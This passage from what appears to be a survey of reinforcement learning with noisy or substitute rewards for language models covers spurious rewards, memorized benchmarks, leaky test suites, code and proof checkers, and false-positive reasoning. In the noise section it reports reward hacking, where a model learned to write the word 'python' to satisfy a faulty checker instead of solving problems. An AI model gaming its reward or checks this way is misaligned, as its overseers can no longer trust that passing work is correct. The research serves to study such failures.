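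*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the outputs and does not exploit information in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that *Exploration vs Exploitation* also found the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal and observed gains on models outside the Qwen family. The code habit can't fully explain the gains either. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although it almost never wrote code before or after training.

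### Memorized benchmarks

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the MATH-500 experiment with the same setup and again found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it. To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

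The same paper found that the official chat template, the fixed wording around each question, sharply lowered the Qwen base model's accuracy. Training on spurious rewards then raised accuracy to roughly the level the model had reached by greedy decoding without the template, so much of the apparent gain was a recovery of accuracy lost to the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memorization account by hypothesizing that spurious training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

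Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025 fit the contamination account, since those problems postdate the models' training data. On these problems, the gold reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But contamination may not explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem, even though neither version contained a real problem. An instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

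The exact mechanism is still disputed, but it is fairly safe to conclude that a high MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5-Math model is weak evidence that the labels taught it anything.

### When wrong labels do more harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first checked the incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the comparison program had failed to match the same answer written in a different notation. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove the correct labels, which excluded 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

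Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on this cleaned set of errors scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC than the same model trained on correct labels. The average drop across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Algorithms designed to handle noise did no better than plain GRPO.

Zhu and Kang go a little too far in concluding that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, training on incorrect labels already gave results 5 points worse than training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found a difference of 9 points. Like Shao and colleagues, they also found that the model trained on wrong labels beat the original model on single attempts. With several attempts per problem, it fell behind the original by up to 6.1 points. This resembles sharpening,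 since the model became more reliable but solved fewer problems overall.

They attribute the loss to the fact that the wrong labels were the model's own answers, which it could easily produce again. With these labels, the model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones, and its outputs became less varied sooner. They call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Wilson and colleagues also studied labels taken from the model's own mistakes, and found that these errors cancel. This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's result, because the errors cancel only if enough labels are correct to supply the shared direction, and at 100% noise none are. Zhu and Kang also trained for three epochs on a fixed set of labels, so they rewarded the same wrong answers repeatedly, whereas Wilson and colleagues took a new vote at every step. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang found only a small loss. Wilson and colleagues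 emphasize the agreement between updates, but their gold run ended 7 points of maj@64 ahead of the vote, which is a similar loss.

The word "random" also covers different experiments. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model. A coin toss rewards half of all responses regardless of content, whereas a random number almost never matches any response, so most groups produce no update. When one response out of 16 matches by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, although its answer is almost certainly wrong. That may be why this kind of noise reduced accuracy so much.

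The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Lv and colleagues that inverted the rewards on whole questions. With 40% of the questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although correct answers still earned more reward on average. One possible reason is that the gold signal was less consistent for Llama. Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.44 between two independent gold updates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, so Llama may need a larger batch to average out the noise.

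The most harmful errors are those a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any response containing the word "python". The same word earned a reward on every question, so the errors all pushed the model in the same direction. Accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. When the checker accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

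Errors made by people are harder to classify. For a realistic test, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original labels instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. These models are much larger than those in most experiments on noise, and none was close to unaffected by the errors. The experiment doesn't show how systematic the annotators' mistakes were, but ambiguous wording and misread database columns could well cause similar errors in many queries.

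### Tests that accept wrong programs

In programming, a set of tests replaces the answer key, and a weak set accepts some wrong programs every time they appear. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effects of these errors in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

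Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds per condition. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and from the additional tests in the other. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, and used the additional tests to score all models on held-out tasks.

The weak tests could teach a model to write wrong programs. For the three models, every accepted program failed the additional, stronger tests in 11.9%, 13.7% and 13.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program. In these groups, only programs that the additional tests rejected received positive advantage. Some of those rejections were mistakes, because the additional tests also contain errors. Zhang's detailed audit confirmed that between 45% and 63% of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the additional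 ones were wrong.

Despite this, the first model's accuracy on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower with the weak tests than with the strong ones. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, well within the preregistered margin of 1.5. But both conditions improved on the original model by less than 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 would still be a substantial part of the gain.

Exploratory analyses suggest that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching new ones. For the first model, false positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training. In the other two models, the share stayed flat or fell. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on tasks with persistent errors. For 9 of 11 such error patterns, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after it among programs that passed the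 weak tests. A check of the original model's samples, which takes little compute, predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

These errors resemble the ones that cancel in Wilson and colleagues' analysis. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task usually has no counterpart in the next task, so the model has no general trick to learn. By contrast, the word "python" in Egashira's experiment worked everywhere. A larger model or a longer run might find a trick that works across many weak test suites, but Zhang saw no growth in an 800-step follow-up.

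### What a noisy key still provides

An answer key with random errors still supplies outside information. If right and wrong responses are equally common, a verdict with a 30% chance of being flipped carries about 0.12 bit instead of 1. One update in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues used 4,096 verdicts, so even at that error rate it could receive up to about 490 bits. At a 50% error rate, the verdicts carry no information. Training can tolerate random flips because the key is redundant, with many entries pushing the model in the same direction, so no single entry matters much.

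That redundancy partly supports the elicitation reading. In the gradient measurements, the shared direction outweighed the differences between prompts once a batch contained about 40 to 70 prompts. A signal that so few questions can identify probably reflects a general way of working, such as finishing the solution or checking the options, much more than the answers to particular questions. But pass@k was lower after training on wrong labels, and there was a gap in maj@64 between the vote and the gold reward. These results suggest that correct entries contribute something beyond a general way of working.

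A user without an answer key can't create one that is 30% wrong at random, because that requires starting with correct answers and changing some of them. The available substitutes are the model's own votes, another model's judgments, weak tests or hurried annotators. Their errors may be systematic, and checking for that also requires some correct answers.

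## Experiments that replace the answer key with other outside checks

An answer key is only one outside source of information about whether a model's answer is correct. A Python interpreter can compute what a program returns even if nobody has written the result down, and a proof checker can verify a new proof. Methods that use such checks are often called "zero data" or "label-free". Most of them drop human answers but keep external grounding, which is correctness information that does not depend on the model being trained.

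Some methods with these labels still use human answers. He and colleagues count unlabelled text as a source of external rewards and give the example of RPT, which rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a text. That token is a reference answer from outside the model, so the text, which people wrote for other purposes, works as a very large answer key.

The other substitutes differ in what they consult and in what they can certify.

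| Check | What it consults | What acceptance guarantees | Do its errors depend on the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | The rules of Python | The answer agrees with what the program does | No, but the model may choose the questions |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | Every step of the proof is valid | No |
| Tool-checked vote | A verifier's code and the model's own votes | Nothing certain | Partly |
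| Partial key | Reference answers to some of the questions | The final answer is right, on those questions | Only on the other questions |
| Learned judge | Another model | Nothing certain | Possibly, if the two models make the same mistakes |

### Code execution

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use Python to replace both the questions and the answers of a training set. A single model has two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program $p$ and an input $i$. Python runs the program and records the output $o = p(i)$. As the solver, the same model then sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest. There are three kinds of task:

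- Deduction: the solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: the solver finds an input that produces a given output. Python runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that works.
- Induction: the solver writes a program from a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs. Python then tests the program on pairs the solver has not seen.

Suppose the program adds up the squares of a list of numbers and the input is [1, 2, 3]. Python returns 14, which is the reference answer for deduction. For abduction, [3, 2, 1] would also be correct, because it gives 14 too. R-Zero also has a model write its own problems, but it takes the reference answer from a majority vote among the solver's responses. If most of them were 12, R-Zero would reward 12 even though Python would return 14.

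Python also filters the proposals. A task is valid only if the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output on two runs. Two runs are a fairly weak test of consistency, since a program that returns an unusual value once in a hundred runs would pass about 98% of the time. Nothing checks whether the description in an induction task matches the program, so some of these tasks may mislead the solver.

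The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues write that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875, compared with 0.5 for four successes. Unlike majority-vote labels, Python's output is equally reliable for hard and easy programs.

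The executor computes every label from the program, the input and the rules of Python, so it adds no facts about the world. It can correct a model that traces a loop wrongly, but it could not supply the answer to where Billy was waiting for his wife, because no calculation produces "train station".

Training began with one trivial example, a program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table compares the results with those of models that other groups trained on curated problems.

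| Starting model | Training | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 57,000 problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| | AceCoder with a rule-based reward, 22,000 problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
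| | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo, curated mathematics problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

The gains in mathematics are impressive because the model trained only on programs it had written itself. Zhao and colleagues' best 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than any earlier model trained on curated data, but it started from the coding version of Qwen2.5, while its closest rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, and on Llama it finished 1.3 points behind SimpleRL-Zoo. These differences are small, and the models come from separate projects with different settings and amounts of computation. The results suggest that code execution can replace much of what curated problems provide, but not that it is better.

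The questions also seem to matter less than the checking. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, not the proposer, the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.8 to 45.4, still well above the original 39.8. Training only on deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker checks the whole argument, not just the answer. Lean is a formal language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. In 2022, Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration to Lean. A model proposes proof steps, a search tries to combine them into complete proofs, and the proofs that Lean accepts become training data for the next round. The loop needs formal statements to prove but no reference proofs, because Lean's rules determine whether a proof is valid, as the rules of Hex determine who wins.

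A model asked whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even might write that 3 + 5 = 8, that 8 is even, and that the claim is therefore true. STaR's filter keeps this rationale if the answer key lists "true". Lean, a proof checker, rejects it because one example doesn't prove a general statement. When a proof checker determines the reward, every step in a rewarded proof is valid, although some may be unnecessary.

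Lean only certifies the formal statement it receives, so the original problem must first be translated into that form. According to He and colleagues, AlphaProof trained on millions of automatically translated problems. A translation can change the problem without anyone noticing. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and using natural numbers instead of integers may produce a different theorem. This kind of error does less harm in training than a wrong entry in an answer key, because the model still learns from a valid proof, though of the wrong theorem, whereas a wrong key rewards an incorrect answer. The translation error matters more when someone counts the original problem as solved.

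He and colleagues argue that such checks can support training for much longer than a model's own confidence can, because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. This is convincing for proof checkers but less so for ordinary programming, where a compiler confirms only that a program is well formed and the reward depends on tests, which may be weak. Their paper gives no training results for proof checkers. Its experiment with what they call external rewards was the Countdown run, where the trained model judged its own expressions.

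Both kinds of check depend on answers being much easier to check than to find. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds. In LADDER, which He and colleagues give as another example, a model looks for the integral of a function and a program tests the proposed formula numerically at sampled points. Most questions in CommonsenseQA have no comparable procedure for checking answers.

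### Tool-checked voting

Competition mathematics is in between, because the problems have definite answers but often no cheap check. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a Python check to the majority vote. For each response, a second language model, the verifier, reads the problem and the response and writes a short program that recalculates the answer. The response counts as verified if the program's output matches its final answer. Verified responses then get $\omega$ votes and the others get one:

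$$\tilde y=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb 1(a_i=a),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if response } i \text{ is verified},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As in ordinary test-time training, every response that agrees with the winning answer $\tilde y$ receives a reward of 1.

Checking an answer by running a program is more like attempting the problem a second time than proving the answer correct. The interpreter executes the program correctly, but the program may be wrong. If the verifier's program is based on the same misreading of the problem as the model's answer, it will produce the same wrong answer and the check will pass.

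The weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, about one and a half more problems out of 30. On MATH-500 the same model rose from 73.0% to 74.6%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The fact that the weighted vote won every comparison is better evidence than the size of any single gain. Liao and colleagues include no run with the real answers, so these results don't show how much of the gain from an answer key the method achieves.

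The verifier was surprisingly inaccurate, judging only 73.3% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses correctly. It approved 59.1% of the correct responses, but only 39.4% of the responses it approved were correct. These figures imply that about 20% of all responses were correct, so rejecting every response would have been more accurate, at about 80%.

The verifier could still improve the vote because it approved correct responses more often than wrong ones (59% against about 23%). With $\omega=5$, a correct response counts for about 3.4 votes on average and a wrong one for about 1.9, so a correct answer can beat a wrong answer that is up to 1.75 times as common. With the proportions in the dog example, 30% for the correct answer and 40% for the wrong one, the correct answer would usually win with enough samples. This calculation assumes that the verifier approves all wrong answers equally often. If it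 approves the most common wrong answer more often than the others, the advantage shrinks or reverses.

Several variations help to separate the contributions of the verifier and the interpreter:

- Without code execution, a 1.5B verifier still raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 18.3% on AIME 2024. Execution added the remaining 2.5 points.
- When the trained model also served as the verifier, the gain over plain voting was only 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, it was nearly as large as with the separate verifier.
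- A 0.5B verifier made the results worse than plain voting. It often copied the answer from the response into a program that simply printed it, so Python confirmed whatever the model had written.

The gains probably don't come from the verifier's own mathematical knowledge, since the 1.5B verifier scored only 1.7% on AIME. Liao and colleagues also used labels to develop the method, comparing values of the weight $\omega$ by benchmark accuracy. The exact value mattered little, though, and a weight of 2 did almost as well as 5.

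The largest improvement came on a task with a more reliable check. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. Then A must be a knave and B a knight. The verifier translates the statements into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checks whether the proposed solution satisfies them. On puzzles with two characters, plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the checked vote raised it to 78.5%. Translation is the only major source of error left, and it is easy for such short puzzles.

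### Partial keys

Another option is to keep the answer key but consult it less often. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train with real answers for about 20% of the questions and use majority votes for some of the rest. Their method, CARE, chooses during training which questions to label, whereas semi-supervised methods such as TRAPO and MemReward start with a fixed set of labelled questions.

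The choice depends on how much a correct label would change the update. Let $A$ be the vector of GRPO advantages for a group of responses with the real answer and $\tilde A$ the vector with the majority vote. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2.$$

If the vote is right, the gap is zero. Suppose that $m$ of $G$ responses give a wrong majority answer and $k$ give the right one, with at least one right response. Since both advantage vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula becomes

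$$s=\sqrt{2G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{mk}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right)}.$$

If four of eight responses to the dog question are "jump up", three are the correct answer, "bark", and one is something else, the gap is about 5.3. If four are "jump up" and none are "bark", the gap is only about 2.8, because the key could prevent a harmful update but there would be no correct response to reward. The measure therefore favours questions where the majority vote is wrong but at least one response is correct, which count towards pass@k but not maj@k.

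Calculating the gap requires the answer, so CARE predicts the gap instead. One small neural network estimates whether the vote is right, using the model's internal activations, the distribution of answers and the length of the responses. On the mathematics problems, CARE keeps the pseudo-labels for the 10% or 25% of questions with the most reliable votes, depending on the model. A second network predicts how many of the minority responses are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE uses real labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps. It discards the remaining questions, which make up more than half of the total.

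Wang, Lu and colleagues trained four models on DAPO-17k for two epochs. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | 20% random labels, votes for the rest | CARE | Full key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
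| Phi4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE closed between 55% and 100% of the gap between voting and the full key. Labelling a random 20% of the questions gave almost no benefit, because the wrong votes on the other questions still caused training to collapse. Every selection method that Wang, Lu and colleagues compared did better when they trained on the labelled questions alone than when they also used votes for the rest. They also stabilized training by removing only the wrong votes, though identifying them required the full key. Leaving out doubtful pseudo-labels therefore seems at least as important as adding correct ones.

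The results were even clearer on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to eight characters. Qwen3-8B-Base started at 12.4%, fell to 9.4% with votes alone, and reached 91.0% with CARE, close to the 92.7% it reached with the full answer key. The random baseline stands in for the semi-supervised methods without reproducing them, so the comparison doesn't show that TRAPO or MemReward would fail.

The 20% budget was a chosen setting rather than a measured minimum. With 17,398 problems, it amounts to about 3,500 labels per epoch, or 7,000 over the whole run. If the second epoch selected different questions from the first, the method would have used up to 40% of the key. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 40% budget performed as well as the full key, and an 80% budget performed better. A smaller key can't provide more information, so the second result must be due to chance or to leaving out unhelpful questions.

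It is also unclear how long training would remain stable, since the most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues lasted about twice as long as these runs before it collapsed. The runs also used different amounts of computation. For Qwen3-4B-Base, training took 28.7 hours with the full key and 22.2 hours with CARE, partly because the model with the full key learned to write longer responses. A comparison over equal training time could therefore give a different gap.

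CARE's labels change the updates, unlike the roughly 170 labels that Shafayat and colleagues used only to decide when to stop. This is why CARE can keep improving after voting starts to fail.

### Learned judges

A learned judge is a model that scores responses. It may be a reward model trained on human judgments or a general language model given grading instructions. Yang and colleagues describe this approach as moving human judgment into a reusable evaluator, and warn that the scores are still proxies for what people want. The reward model in the original version of GRPO was in effect an indirect and imperfect copy of an answer key.

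A judge with fixed parameters prevents the feedback loop of majority voting because it does not become more confident in "jump up" as that answer becomes more common among the responses. But it can still share the model's mistakes. If both learned from similar text that dogs greet each other by jumping up, the judge will reward that wrong answer from the first step. Models from the same family are especially likely to share such mistakes, and the verifiers and several of the trained models in the experiments by Liao and colleagues came from the Qwen2.5 family.

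The verifier without code execution is a small test of a learned judge. It provided half of the total gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, so a separate model's judgments can be useful even without a tool. But the verifier only adjusted the weights of a vote, and the model could not earn a reward directly by getting its approval. The off-the-shelf reward model that Wilson and colleagues measured also gave updates close to the answer key's, but only on responses from a model that had not yet trained against it. Over many updates, the model may learn to write responses that the judge overrates, and the judge's agreement with the key could then fall.

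DeepSeekMath-V2 takes its rewards from self-verification, although He et al. mention it alongside AlphaProof in their discussion of formal proofs. A model checking a proof can make mistakes that a formal checker can't.

Learned judges are most useful where no easy check exists, such as in creative writing and open-ended questions. The experiments with verifiers and partial keys used mathematics and logic puzzles, where researchers could measure the substitute's errors against known answers. For an essay, a researcher would have to compare the judge with human readers, who may disagree with one another.

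## Audits of the reasoning behind correct answers

Filtering with an answer key checks only a rationale's final answer, so it can keep false positives, in which wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. To find out how common these are, researchers have asked people or language models to read solutions whose answers matched the key.

### The expected share of lucky passes

Some simple arithmetic gives a first estimate. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of a model's samples has sound reasoning and always matches the key, while each of the other samples matches it by luck with probability $e$. The accuracy is then $p=a+(1-a)e$, and the unsound share of the accepted samples is

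$$u=\frac{(1-a)e}{a+(1-a)e}=\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The expression on the right depends only on the accuracy and the chance of a lucky match, so it can be calculated without reading any rationales.

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so $e$ is 0.2 for random guesses. At GPT-J's initial accuracy of 36.6%, the formula gives an unsound share of about 43%, or about 1,500 of the 3,600 rationales that would pass the filter in the first round. At the final accuracy of 72.5%, the share is about 9%. Fewer options make the problem much worse. With two options and 60% accuracy, a fifth of the samples have sound reasoning, half of the rest pass by luck, and about 67% of the accepted samples are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of STaR, writing that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor rationales, and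 that filtering these out is an open problem.

The formula is simplified. Real rationales can be partly sound, and a sound one fails the check if the key is wrong. Unsound samples also do better than random guesses when the model picks up on simple cues. At the 30% accuracy that such heuristics reach on CommonsenseQA, the unsound shares rise from 43% and 9% to 74% and 16%. Training may also raise $e$, because each unsound rationale that passes the check reinforces the habit that produced it. The formula doesn't cover STaR's hinted rationales, because the model sees the answer before writing them.

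### Bad rationales in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues list several kinds of bad reasoning that they found behind correct answers on CommonsenseQA.

- Restating the question: Asked what someone might get from learning about science, GPT-J wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and answered "increased knowledge".
- Begging the question: A singer's foot got caught on a wire, and he had a small what? GPT-J began by requiring something that would make the singer stumble, then answered "stumble".
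- Red herrings: A squirrel ran home, so what was the small dog barking up? GPT-J noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree".

Sometimes GPT-J gave no reason, or treated a general question as if it knew the person in it. In runs where some training examples included hints, it responded to the question about Billy and his wife by writing that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and that the answer was therefore "train station". The answer matched the key, but the reasoning supported a different option.

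The rationale about science and knowledge is true and relevant but hardly explains anything, so its flaw is harder to identify. The hinted rationale for the dog question, that dogs bark to communicate with each other, has the same problem. Someone who counts such rationales as unsound will report a much higher error rate than someone who counts only false or irrelevant statements. Zelikman and colleagues give examples but no counts, though they say that rationales beg the question less often than they restate it and that missing justifications are rare.

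The STaR paper also reports a small test with human readers, using 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before training and after STaR without rationalization. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked three rationales for each of ten questions by how well they justified the answer. One rationale came from the original model, one from the trained model and one from a person. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the original model's ($p=0.039$), and 74% more likely to rank it above the human one ($p<0.001$).

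Zelikman and colleagues don't read the second result as a sign of human-level reasoning. The human rationales came from an earlier dataset of poor quality, and one version of it contains the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times. The first result is more informative because it suggests that training on answers improved the reasoning even on questions the model could already answer. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the rationales are sound. On a question about the result of civil action, both models answered "going to court". The original model's rationale mentioned a lawsuit, while the trained model's said that people who go to court are likely to have hurt feelings.

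### More attempts, more luck

When a model makes several attempts at each question, more lucky guesses pass the answer check on questions it can't solve. On a five-option question, one random guess is right 20% of the time, but at least one of ten is right 89% of the time. This may partly explain why sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 made STaR's results worse. Zelikman and colleagues write that training on bad reasoning prevented generalization. Ten samples also took about ten times as long as one.

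More sampling can also help. Yuan and colleagues' rejection sampling, also at a temperature of 0.7, improved most of their models on GSM8K. GSM8K answers are numbers rather than one of five options, so fewer guesses match the answer key, and the Python check removed samples with faulty arithmetic.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for the unsound share in *Mining or Synthesis?* and use it to argue against large numbers of samples. They reason that if a model fails a problem many times before one attempt passes, its true ability on that problem is probably low, so the passing attempt is more likely to be a false positive. To test this, they grouped mathematics problems by the number of attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Human experts and two language models then re-evaluated a random sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the percentage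 that each judge considered false positives.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All three judges found more false positives on problems that took more attempts, as Rao and colleagues predicted. But the increase was much slower than the formula implies if $e$ is the same for every problem. A pass rate of one in two and an unsound share of 28% mean that $e/(1-e)$ is 0.28. With that value, the unsound share should be 56% when one in three attempts passes, 84% at one in four, and an impossible 112% at one in five. Lucky matches may be rarer on harder problems, or a few attempts may give a poor estimate of the model's true pass rate, and probably both are true. The formula is therefore more useful for warning that false positives increase on harder problems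 than for predicting by how much.

### False positives in competition mathematics

Competition answers are hard to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. By the formula, less than 1% of correct answers would be lucky at 20% accuracy. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a far higher rate.

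Mang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with a gold reward and another with a reward for good reasoning. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics then read correct solutions by both models, up to four per problem from each model. The researchers also used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model, to judge the same solutions. The following table pools the two trained models and is calculated from the researchers' counts.

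| Benchmark | Correct answers | Unsound according to the annotators | Unsound according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All four | 859 | 35% | 45% |

For the model with the gold reward alone, the annotators judged 152 of 403 correct answers unsound, or 37.7%.

Mang and colleagues sorted the errors into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was skipping a necessary condition, for example by dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero. In 22 cases, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence. One problem gave a point's position after six repetitions of a three-step movement and asked where the point started. The model counted each step as a whole repetition, so it undid only six steps, or two repetitions. Its answer was still correct because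 any two repetitions return the point to where it was.

Another 21 cases were what Mang and colleagues call Miracle Steps, in which the correct result appears without a valid derivation. For one problem, the model tried two pairs of functions that didn't work, then proposed the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair for $n=1$ and declared it the only solution. Generalizing from a few examples in this way was a separate type, also with 21 cases. The remaining types were unproven assumptions that happened to hold (18) and errors that didn't affect the answer (15).

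These standards are strict enough that the annotators could count a solution as a false positive for one missing condition. The paper's examples include a correct derivation with a slip in an optional final check. Coincidences and Miracle Steps, where the reasoning doesn't produce the answer, make up only 43 of the 131 errors. The overall rate of 35% therefore includes many solutions that a teacher might accept with a few marks deducted.

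To find out where the Miracle Steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four random guesses would include the correct AIME answer about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other false positives. The model can therefore often reach the answer, or come close, without the written reasoning. Mang and colleagues consider memorization from pretraining a likely reason, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The model may also do part of the calculation internally and narrow the answer to a few plausible numbers.

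Stronger models made such errors less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. The annotators classed 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers as false positives, along with 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These were leading models in 2025, and the problems were chosen to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use or to current models. o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning harder to assess and may have raised its count.

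### How reliable the judges are

Reading mathematical solutions is slow and expensive, so Mang and colleagues used Gemini for their larger counts. Gemini flagged 388 solutions as unsound, but the annotators considered 93 of them sound, almost a quarter. On MATH-500, the annotators disagreed with 50 of its 94 flags. These figures contradict the paper's claim that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations". The reported precision of 98.1% covers only the solutions Gemini approved. It means that few of those were unsound, and doesn't measure how often Gemini's flags were right.

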